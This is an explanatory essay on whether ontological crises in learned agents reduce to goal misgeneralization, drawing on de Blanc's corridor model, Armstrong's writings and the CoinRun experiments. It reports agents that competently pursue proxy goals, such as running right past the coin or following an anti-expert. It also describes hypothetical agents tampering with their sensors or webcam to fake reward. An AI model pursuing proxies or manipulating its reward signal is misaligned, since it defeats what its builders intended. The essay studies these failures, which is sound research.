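# Whether ontological crises in learned neural agents reduce to goal misgeneralization

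## The question and the two kinds of failure

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal, which was stated in terms of the old model, is no longer well defined in the new one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The literature on ontological crises goes back at least to 2011 and mostly concerns hypothetical agents whose programmers wrote their goals explicitly. The term "goal misgeneralization" spread in 2022 with experiments on neural networks, where nobody writes the goal into the system. Researchers disagree about whether such networks can have ontological crises and, if so, whether these are anything more than goal misgeneralization.

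### Agents with a written goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. One way to give an artificial agent a goal is with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. The agent also needs a world model, which predicts what it will observe and what its actions will cause. It uses the world model to predict the results of each available action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

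An agent can assign utilities only to the states that its world model can represent, not to every possible state of the world. The set of states, objects and concepts in which an agent models its world is its ontology, so a utility function maps an ontology to numbers. De Blanc writes this as U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the ontology the agent starts with and ℝ is the set of real numbers. Programmers can write U by hand as long as they can read O₀. If the agent then learns more and replaces O₀ with a better ontology, O₁, U has no value for any of the new states in O₁.

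One example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and the quantum ontology that the agent later adopts may contain no atoms. The agent's predictions are better than before, but its goal is no longer defined, so it cannot rank its options until U is translated into the new ontology.

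The term also applies to people. LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild preferences that rested on the old view of life. But a better understanding of the world causes a crisis only if the agent can no longer use the old ontology for its goal. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) argues that people who learn physics mostly keep their everyday ontology and utility functions, and add a few heuristics for using the new formulas in limited circumstances. They never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. An artificial agent might likewise predict with one set of concepts and evaluate with another.

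### Agents with a learned goal

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the network receives an observation (the pixels of a video game, for instance) and returns an action. The part of the network that chooses the action is the policy, or actor. A program outside the network scores what happens, and this score is the training reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Many of these networks also have a value head, or critic, which estimates how much future reward to expect from a situation. During training, an action counts as good if it led to more reward than the value head predicted.

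Neither the training reward nor the value head is a utility function in de Blanc's sense. The reward comes from outside the network, which can keep acting without it after training. The value head is inside the network and assigns numbers to situations, but those numbers come from training and can be badly wrong in situations that training did not include. An observer therefore has to infer the network's goal from its behaviour. The intended goal is the goal that the training reward or score expresses, and the behavioural goal is the goal that best explains what the trained system does. Training brings the two closer together, but only in situations that occur during training.

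*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that produced both kinds of failure. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot just as skilfully, steering round obstacles and accumulating negative reward, even though its observations included that reward. This is goal misgeneralization, because the intended goal was to visit the spheres in the right order but the agent's behavioural goal was to follow its partner. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, in which the system stops acting competently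 in the new situation. Goal misgeneralization does more damage here, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random would usually end with a reward of 0 or 1.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known case, in which an agent runs to the right-hand end of a game level instead of fetching the coin. The paper also gives a formal test based on the agent's path through the new environment, τ. It compares p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if some agent pursuing some reward produced it, with p_dev(τ), its probability if a policy that optimizes nothing did. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

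Shah and colleagues' definition is wider because it also applies outside reinforcement learning. It covers, for example, a language model whose prompt contained ten worked problems, each with two unknown variables. When the model was then given a sum with no unknowns, it asked the user "What's 6?" before answering. The definition is narrower in requiring that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they take to mean that a little tuning would get it to perform the task. If the system lacks that capability, they classify the error as a capability failure.

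Both definitions are about behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that the system need not contain any internal representation of a goal. The definition of an ontological crisis, by contrast, is about the terms in which the agent internally represents its goal and what happens to those terms. Much of the disagreement about ontological crises and goal misgeneralization comes from this difference, because a correct description of an agent's behaviour can leave open what happened inside it.

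### A change in the situations and a change in the network

Replacing the expert with the anti-expert is an input shift, which changes the situations the agent encounters but not its internal representations. The network kept the same weights but received a kind of observation it had not encountered in training.

A representation change is a change in how the agent internally encodes situations, and it can happen even when the situations stay the same. Suppose the sphere-visiting agent had kept training, and its single internal signal for "the partner" had split into two, one for a partner that earns reward and one for a partner that loses it. The room, the spheres and the bots could be exactly as before, but the network would encode them differently, which would change the signals that its habit of following could be tied to.

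Input shift and representation change often occur together, because new situations commonly lead a network in training to form new representations. They are still worth distinguishing. De Blanc described an ontological crisis as a consequence of representation change, while Langosco and colleagues' account of goal misgeneralization assumes input shift, meaning that some aspect of the environment changes between training and test.

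### Where the reduction claim comes from

The suggestion that the two problems are one predates the term "goal misgeneralization". AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made it in *Ontological crisis = out of environment behaviour?*, a note of a few sentences that he marked as a stub and that LessWrong dates to 13 January 2016. Out-of-environment behaviour, as he used the term, is when an AI that performs well in its training environment goes wrong in a more general one. He reasoned that in both cases the AI has learned to respond to certain regular features of its environment, and those features then disappear. This happens in an ontological crisis because the features turn out to differ from how the AI's model represented them, and in the other case because the environment has changed and no longer supports them. He suggested that both errors could be seen as imperfect extrapolation from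 partial training data.

De Blanc had already come close to this in the closing remarks of his paper. He wrote that one could specify a single model instead of an old one and a new one, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. In that setup, an ontological crisis is a problem of generalization.

The reduction claim holds that every ontological crisis in a learned network is a case of goal misgeneralization. Armstrong's note falls short of this claim because out-of-environment behaviour is a broader category, which includes both the agent that gets stuck near the top of the map and the agent that follows the wrong leader. The reduction claim also requires that the network stay competent through the crisis and pursue a different goal afterwards. The narrower vocabulary came later. Langosco and colleagues took the term "goal misgeneralization" from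 Shah and his co-authors, after using "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their own work.

Armstrong kept to the unifying view. In AXRP's 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he placed ontology changes and small changes of input "on a continuum", with a new physics at one end and the question of whether a car in a new colour is still a car at the other. His toy example falls somewhere in between. An AI is rewarded for images of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them, while images of unsmiling people have "sad". Later the AI becomes able to change the text and produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Until then, the smile and the word had always appeared together, so neither the reward nor the AI's model had to distinguish them. Armstrong said the change could be described as the AI gaining a new ability or gaining new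 knowledge about the world, and that "either way is a good way of modeling what's happened."

That answer is reasonable given Armstrong's aim, which was to find a single method that handles all such cases, but it is weaker as support for the reduction claim. Things at opposite ends of a continuum can differ a great deal. In the same interview, Armstrong said that the repainted car has one trivial extrapolation, whereas with extreme ontology changes it is really not clear what to do. He also said that things will go "hideously wrong" if the AI's world model changes and its goals stay as they were originally defined, which fits a crisis better than an input shift.

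One commenter under the 2016 note thought the two problems were a little different, because an agent can get through an ontological crisis if it keeps a store of labelled examples to define things by. The comment does not spell out the procedure, but presumably the agent has recordings of situations, each labelled good or bad. When its ontology changes, it describes the same recordings in the new concepts and works out again what the good ones have in common. It can then still compute the regular features that Armstrong described as missing, though in a different way. The commenter added that out-of-environment behaviour can run into basic limits on extrapolation, and that only more data would fix this, not a better agent.

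This has some merit. Raw recordings do not depend on the ontology the way a hand-written utility function does, and de Blanc noted that the set of possible sensory inputs stays the same when an agent's ontology changes. But the stored examples help only if their labels determine the right answer in the new concepts, and they may not. A comment under *Implications of automated ontology identification*, another post on the forum, gives the general argument. Two settings can share all the labelled easy cases but differ in the correct answer for some further case. No method that uses only the labels can be right in both, so a safe one has to answer "no" or "maybe". Armstrong gave a simple example on AXRP. The training images show a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". The next image shows a zero above a one. The stored examples fit a rule about the top digit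 and a rule about the bottom digit equally well, however carefully the agent redescribes them.

So the commenter's distinction holds when the new ontology only redescribes what the examples already determine. But if the new ontology separates things that always appeared together in the examples, the crisis is subject to the same limit on extrapolation that the commenter applied only to out-of-environment behaviour.

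### What "reduces to" could mean

The claim that ontological crises reduce to goal misgeneralization can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

Someone who says that ontological crises reduce to goal misgeneralization may mean that every crisis in a learned network meets the definition of goal misgeneralization. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a crisis is a situation and goal misgeneralization is only one of its possible outcomes. A network might carry its goal over into its new concepts without any harm, or it might lose its capabilities. Among the possible results of a crisis, LessWrong lists an AI that loses all ability to comprehend the world, which would be a capability failure. The version worth testing is that whenever a crisis leaves a network competent but pursuing the wrong goal, "goal misgeneralization" describes what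 happened without leaving out anything important.

The claim can also be about causes. According to Shah and colleagues, misgeneralization is possible because two settings of a network's weights can score equally well in training but produce different behaviour afterwards. Which one training reaches depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance. An ontological crisis is similar because the old goal agrees with several goals in the new ontology, so something else has to determine which one replaces it. Armstrong's note is a claim of this sort. The hard case for the causal claim would be a network whose behavioural goal changed only because its representations changed, with no new situations to extrapolate to.

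The claim may instead be about remedies, meaning that whatever prevents goal misgeneralization would also prevent the damage from ontological crises. The obvious candidate is more varied training. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake. It is unclear whether such variety would protect a goal when the network learns new concepts. People propose different remedies for ontological crises: de Blanc's explicit translation of the utility function, the store of labelled examples, or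 Armstrong's proposal that the AI generate several candidate versions of its reward once features that used to occur together no longer do. The 2016 commenter was objecting to the claim about remedies, and one can accept that objection and still think Armstrong was right about the cause.

Defenders of the reduction claim argue that a learned goal can only generalize well or badly, because a trained network usually has no written utility function that could become undefined. Their opponents regard a change in the network's own concepts as a distinct failure, which can occur without any input shift and which a description of behaviour may miss. A third group expects no crisis, because networks learn gradually and their goals have time to adjust along with their concepts. Some of this group's arguments come from shard theory, which describes a trained agent's values as many learned influences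 on its decisions, each active in certain contexts.

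## A corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent believed

De Blanc does not solve his example of the agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. A solution would need a rule for turning each quantum state into a statement about the movement of atoms. His method for finding such rules works only on models with a finite number of states, and large models would take too much computation, so he tries it on a much smaller one.

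An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into the wall at either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The natural answer is for the agent to stand at the right end of the five-cell corridor. De Blanc allows one alternative by "stretching plausibility a bit". The agent could stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. In the four-cell model, the right end and the fourth cell were the same place, so nobody had to specify which one was the goal.

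### Two models of one corridor

De Blanc represents both ontologies as finite state models. Each has a set of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly, and two kinds of matrix. For every action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state. An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation. Every column stands for the state the agent is in now, and its entries add up to 1. In the four-cell model, O₀, the matrix for moving right is:

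```
        0  0  0  0
T₀ᴿ  =  1  0  0  0
        0  1  0  0
        0  0  1  1
```

The first column has its 1 in the second row because a step right from the first cell leads to the second. The last column has its 1 in the last row because the wall stops the agent. The matrix for the five-cell model, O₁, has the same pattern with one more row and column. A₀ and A₁ both have three rows, one for each possible observation, but A₀ has four columns and A₁ has five.

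The two models share their actions and observations, which de Blanc treats as fixed by the agent's body. The method does not use the labels on the states, so an agent has to find the right end in the new model by what each cell leads to and what it can see there, rather than by looking for a cell called "right end".

### How the method translates the goal

The old utility function assigns numbers to the four old cells, but the agent needs numbers for the five new ones. De Blanc looks for a map φ: O₁ → O₀ from new cells to old ones. The new utility function is then U ∘ φ, which maps a new cell to an old one and looks up the old cell's utility. The map can also be probabilistic, sending a new cell to several old cells with a probability for each. The new cell's utility is then the average of the old cells' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

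If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should nearly match them. He expects a near match because both are models of the same reality. To measure the match, he adds a second map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which does not have to be a true inverse. With both maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. To simulate the new model with the old one, it starts in a new cell, translates it into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back. The result, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to what the new model predicts directly, T₁ˣ. The observations should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

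"Close" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution, q, approximates another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He treats the models' own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as approximations, and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

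Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two observation terms follow his prose description, not his printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. Those products are undefined because φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has only three rows.

The measure is simpler in the corridor because every step has one possible result and every cell gives one possible observation. Each column of the true matrices therefore contains a single 1, and its divergence is −log q, where q is the probability that the translated model assigns to what actually happens. This divergence is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

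De Blanc's program started from random values for the two maps and improved them by hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that lower the total. It got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
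| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the new middle cell maps to each of the two old middle cells with probability about one half. The old goal gave a utility of 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others, so the new utilities are the bottom row of the table, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should therefore stand at the right end, which matches intuition.

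The goal carries over because the agent can see the right end. Only old cell 4 and new cell 5 produce that observation. If φ sent new cell 4 to old cell 4, the translated model would predict that an agent in new cell 4 sees the right end, when it actually sees neither end. The true observation would then have probability zero, which would make the total infinite. So the observations rule out a translation that has the agent stop one step short.

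### A goal that the agent cannot see

The right end is therefore an easy test. De Blanc reports that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the two ends, but in his own figures the new middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, as its left neighbour with a probability of 0.360, and as its right neighbour with a probability of 0.355.

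He does not try other goals, but his φ is enough to work them out:

| Goal in the four-cell model | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Neither end | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0) |
| The further right, the better | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3) |
| Second cell | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) |

The goal "neither end" is preserved because it matches an observation. "The further right, the better" still ranks the cells in the same order, though the differences in utility between neighboring cells are no longer equal. "Second cell" changes more: new cell 2 still has the highest utility, but the middle cell, third from the left, now has about half as much.

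If utility adds up over time, this affects what the agent does. The agent can only move left or right, so it cannot stay in cell 2, and the best it can do is step out and come back. In the old model, it made no difference whether the agent stepped out to cell 1 or cell 3, because both had a utility of 0 and the average was 0.5 per step. In the new model, going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 gives an average of about 0.75, against 0.5 for cells 1 and 2. The agent now prefers cell 3 to cell 1, although nothing in the programmer's goal called for that preference.

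The 0.503 comes largely from how de Blanc measures distance. Suppose φ sent the new middle cell entirely to old cell 2. In the old model, a step left from there leads to the left end, which his φ⁻¹ translates into the new left end with certainty. The step actually leads to new cell 2, which would have a probability of zero, so the total would again be infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to old cell 3 fails the same way for a step right. With that φ⁻¹, φ therefore has to divide the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3. Even then, the translated model predicts badly. For a step right from the middle cell, it gives the correct result a probability of only 0.36 and puts the agent at the right end with a probability of nearly 0.5.

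Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (dated 21 May 2011) asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence in particular, and pointed out that it is not symmetrical: D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ. The choice of measure probably matters little for the goal of standing at the right end, since any sensible measure would penalize a map that gets the observations wrong. For the second cell, the choice partly determines what the agent values. Another commenter thought it premature to look for an algorithm at all, because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems.

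The second cell supports that complaint, because the correct answer is unclear. If the corridor is longer than the agent believed, "second cell" might simply mean the second from the left, with utilities of (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). But the corridor may have the length the agent always believed, and the new model may only divide it more finely. In that case, the old second cell ran from 25% to 50% of the way along. It covers three quarters of the new second cell and half of the new third, which suggests (0, 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0). The matrices are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the matrices can distinguish the two cases.

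LessWrong's *Ontology identification* gives a similar example from chemistry. An agent wants diamond, which its programmers defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It then learns about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The agent may know every relevant fact about the atom and still not know whether its goal includes it, because that decision is partly about values.

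### Trained policies in the same corridor

The corridor can also illustrate what might happen to a trained network. Suppose a network learns to act in a corridor that really has four cells. The network has a memory and a third action, staying put. Every episode starts at the left end, and the network gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the right end.

Training could produce either of two policies. One moves right until it sees the right end and then stays there. The other counts three steps from the left end and then stays, whatever it sees. Both take the same actions in every training episode, so reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces. If someone adds a fifth cell after training, the first policy walks to the new right end and collects its reward, while the second stops in the fourth cell and earns nothing.

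The counting policy looks like a small case of goal misgeneralization, but it is so simple that it is hard to say whether the network has the wrong goal or only a habit. It walks straight to the fourth cell and stays there, as an agent with the goal of reaching that cell would, and a little more training would probably get it to the right end. If someone moved it back one cell on the way, though, it would finish its three steps and stop in the third cell, so it might not be pursuing the fourth cell either. The partner-following agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment is a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, because it steered round obstacles to keep following its partner.

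De Blanc's agent revises its model of a corridor that has had five cells all along, while the trained policies keep the same weights and are placed in a different corridor. These are nearly pure cases of a representation change and an input shift, respectively, and they need different repairs. Training in corridors of several lengths would eliminate the counting policy, since counting to three would then lose reward. De Blanc's agent, which has a written goal, already has an accurate model of its corridor but needs a utility for each cell in that model.

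Yet both failures can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the hill-climbing had ended at a poor solution, in which φ mapped only new cell 4 to the old right end. If the agent could stay put, it would walk to that cell and stop, just like the counting policy. It would know that the corridor continued for one more cell, and it would plan without error. An observer who saw only one walk down the corridor could not tell the two agents apart.

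In both cases a competent agent goes to the wrong place, and "goal misgeneralization" would describe that outcome. The term would not explain why the agent with the written goal goes there, and Langosco and colleagues' account would not strictly cover that agent, because nothing in its environment changed. The two causes are therefore separable in principle, although this does not refute the reduction claim, which is only about learned networks.

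Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, treats the ontology identification problem as an umbrella term for several different problems. In some, the environment stays the same but the agent's model of it becomes more or less detailed. In others, the level of detail stays the same, but the context changes so much that the agent should reconsider its categories or goals. The lengthened corridor comes close to this second group. This classification would make some input shifts a kind of ontology problem, reversing the claim that ontological crises reduce to goal misgeneralization. But Pärnpuu also argues that the problems grouped under this term need different methods.

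### An agent that never leaves its ontology

One objection to the idea of an ontological crisis is that an agent that reasons with probabilities may never replace its ontology. It starts with a prior, which is a set of possible models of the world with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities on evidence. If its programmers wrote the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, every model the agent can believe is stated in that ontology, and the utility function assigns a value to each. Surprising evidence then cannot make the goal undefined, though it can leave the agent increasingly confused or lead it to explain the new findings with the old concepts.

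An example on LessWrong uses a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations. The variant, "AIXI-atomic", considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its goal is to maximize diamond, and it observes the world through a webcam. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical, because none of its models describes a quantum universe. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows.

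The agent then tries to make as much diamond as possible in the universe that it believes contains this computer. Its utility function works exactly as before. The actual universe contains no carbon atoms of the kind the agent cares about, so the agent has no interest in diamonds there, and it is not obvious what it would do. An agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves the same way as one that believes in such universes but does not care what happens in them.

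Suppose an agent can model only four-cell corridors, but its models may include a hidden catch in the floor that holds it in place for one step. As it walks from left to right in the real, five-cell corridor, it sees "neither end" three times in a row instead of the two it expected. It can explain this with a catch in either the second or the third cell. When the agent reaches the middle of the real corridor, its model places it in the second cell if the catch is there, and in the third cell if the catch is there instead.

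Both explanations can fit everything the agent will ever see, provided that the catch also works in the right way on the return journey. If the agent gives each a probability of one half, the goal "second cell" has expected utilities of (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) over the five real positions, which is almost exactly what de Blanc's map produced. An agent that keeps its old ontology therefore still has a defined goal, but it cannot learn from any observation which place that goal refers to.

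The objection therefore removes the crisis in its strict sense, but leaves the practical danger that a well-defined goal no longer refers to what the programmers meant. This looks more like a failure to generalize, because a definition that worked in situations the programmers knew picks out something strange in unfamiliar ones. If every agent were built this way, it would be easier to defend the claim that ontological crises reduce to goal misgeneralization.

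De Blanc partly anticipated this kind of agent. He suggested that, in practice, the programmer might specify a family of ontologies, write a utility function for one of them and have it translated automatically to all the others before turning the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function and have no crisis while running, but only because the translation problem had been dealt with beforehand. The plan works only for ontologies in the family.

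An agent that is smaller than its world may well need an ontology that was not among its original options. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that Bayesian updating, the standard way of adjusting probabilities to evidence, requires an agent that is large enough from the start to fully model many ways the world might be. A smaller agent also has to use high-level models, such as those of tables and chairs, that do not perfectly match more detailed ones.

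According to LessWrong, an agent trying to make diamond would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. Its representation would then change even though its beliefs about the world had hardly changed.

The objection probably does not apply to neural networks. Nobody writes a network's prior in terms of atoms or cells. A network's design fixes how many internal signals it has but not which concepts they encode, and further training can replace those concepts while the signals stay the same.

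### Why the goal is not simply an observation or a reward

A simpler way to avoid the crisis is for a programmer to define the goal in terms of observations, which stay the same when the ontology changes. In the corridor, the goal would be to see the right end, which would need no translation. A goal that depends on a sequence of observations could even identify the second cell as the one where the agent sees "neither end" immediately after seeing the left end.

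De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent want it to change something in the world, and the observation is only a sign that it has done so. A reward signal, which the standard form of AIXI always tries to maximize, is also only a sign. An agent with such a goal may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to make the change its builders want. If the corridor agent could cover its sensor with a picture of the right-hand wall, it could meet its goal from any cell. In a similar example on LessWrong, AIXI has the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds and could build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it the pictures.

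He would rather write the goal directly in terms of the environment, and he accepts the ontological crisis as a consequence. His argument is a persuasive reason not to want agents that pursue their own inputs, but it does not show that agents with goals about the environment will keep those goals when their ontologies change.

Reinforcement learning might seem to put every trained network on the side that he rejects. Pärnpuu describes it that way, saying that for a network trained through reinforcement learning, maximizing utility means getting the largest possible reward signal. That is a fair description of what the training algorithm selects for, but it is less accurate for the trained network, since both corridor policies keep acting after training and its rewards have stopped. The reward remains well defined however the network's concepts change, but a value head's output may not, because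 it is computed from the network's own encoding of the situation, which can change.

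## CoinRun: the agent that runs right instead of fetching the coin

The two corridor policies were imaginary, but Langosco and colleagues trained real networks in a similar situation. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, saw blades and lava to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only points in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "fetch the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward.

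The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The network chose each action from the current picture alone. They then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach and tested the agent without further training. It still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In slides about the same work, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, which they produced in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the picture.

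They argue that goal misgeneralization has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that carry over to new situations, and there must be a proxy, another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues measured how much the first condition matters in CoinRun. Agents trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, while agents trained on 100,000 completed more than 99%. The value head of an agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized the number of steps to the end, much like the corridor policy that counts to three. The wide variety of layouts in CoinRun prevents this memorization, but the position of the coin never varied.

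### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would do so if it could not see the coin. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

Other measurements suggest the coin's influence is small. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a script that always moved right and jumped or ducked at random. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels and the script in 55.50%. The difference may come entirely from the agent's skill at staying alive.

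A little variety in the coin's position during training changes the agent's behavior a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in testing. Shah and colleagues got agents that fetched coins anywhere in a level by spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20%. But the amount of variety needed differs between games. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had already become an unreliable guide to the cheese.

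### A formal test for pursuing a goal

Running right could be the pursuit of a goal or only a habit. Langosco and colleagues' formal test addresses this by comparing p_agt(τ) with p_dev(τ) for the agent's path, τ. Nobody knows which reward R the agent might be pursuing, or which fixed rule d (a "device") might be producing its actions instead, so the test averages over all the candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

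p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the probabilities the researcher gives to each reward R and each rule d before seeing the path. The first sum is the agent mixture and the second is the device mixture.

These sums are too large to compute for CoinRun, so the researchers checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Every candidate reward gives 1 point for reaching one particular square. A device senses only whether the cell in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The researchers did not train networks for this check. They generated four types of path by rule and computed both mixtures for each:

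| Path | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old goal square, with the goal now elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the path crosses a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

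A smaller number in the two middle columns means a more probable path. The test classifies the third path, a capability failure, as produced by a device and the other three as produced by agents. It does not distinguish the second path from the fourth, because both head efficiently for a square. Only the definition's other condition, a low intended reward, distinguishes them.

The definition behaves sensibly on paths built to illustrate it, but the researcher chooses the set of rewards in the first sum. A high p_agt(τ) means only that some reward in that set explains the path well. It is more practical to score an agent on a suspected proxy goal as well as the intended one, as in the experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), but the researcher still has to think of the proxy first.

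The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the tall, left-facing wall that stood beside every training coin. Langosco and colleagues tested these two explanations against each other and found that the answer depended on which part of the network they looked at.

### Two goals in one network

The agent's network has shared layers that encode the picture, and two smaller parts, the actor and the critic, that use this encoding. To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers collected 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they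 could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable so the agent could run through it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor's behaviour had matched the critic's estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall.

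The experiment supports "move right" as the better description of what the actor does. Summaries often give a slightly different goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes the agent as having learned to go to the end of the level. The two descriptions imply the same behavior unless the agent can move past the end of the level.

The actor and critic can disagree because the agent does not use the critic's value estimate to choose its actions (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*). The critic matters only during training. They also have different jobs. The critic predicts from a picture how soon a reward will come, and a wall is a good sign that it will come soon. The actor chooses a button, and "right" was usually the correct one. These two rules never conflicted in training because every successful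 episode ended at the wall.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difference between the two jobs when they gave the actor and critic separate encodings. On the family of games that includes CoinRun, compared with a shared encoding, the actor's encoding held 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's held 48% less. The critic's encoding held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, both parts used one shared encoding and still ended up with different goals. Knowing the concepts a network uses to encode a situation is therefore not enough to know its goal.

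The actor's goal is the best candidate for the trained agent's goal, because deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour. But if training continued, the critic would matter again. Running through the wall takes the agent from a situation with a high estimate to one with a lower estimate and earns no reward, so the training algorithm would make it less likely. This would probably last only until the critic learned to assign no value to a wall without a coin. Until then, the critic would push the actor towards a goal that nobody could have inferred from the agent's behaviour.

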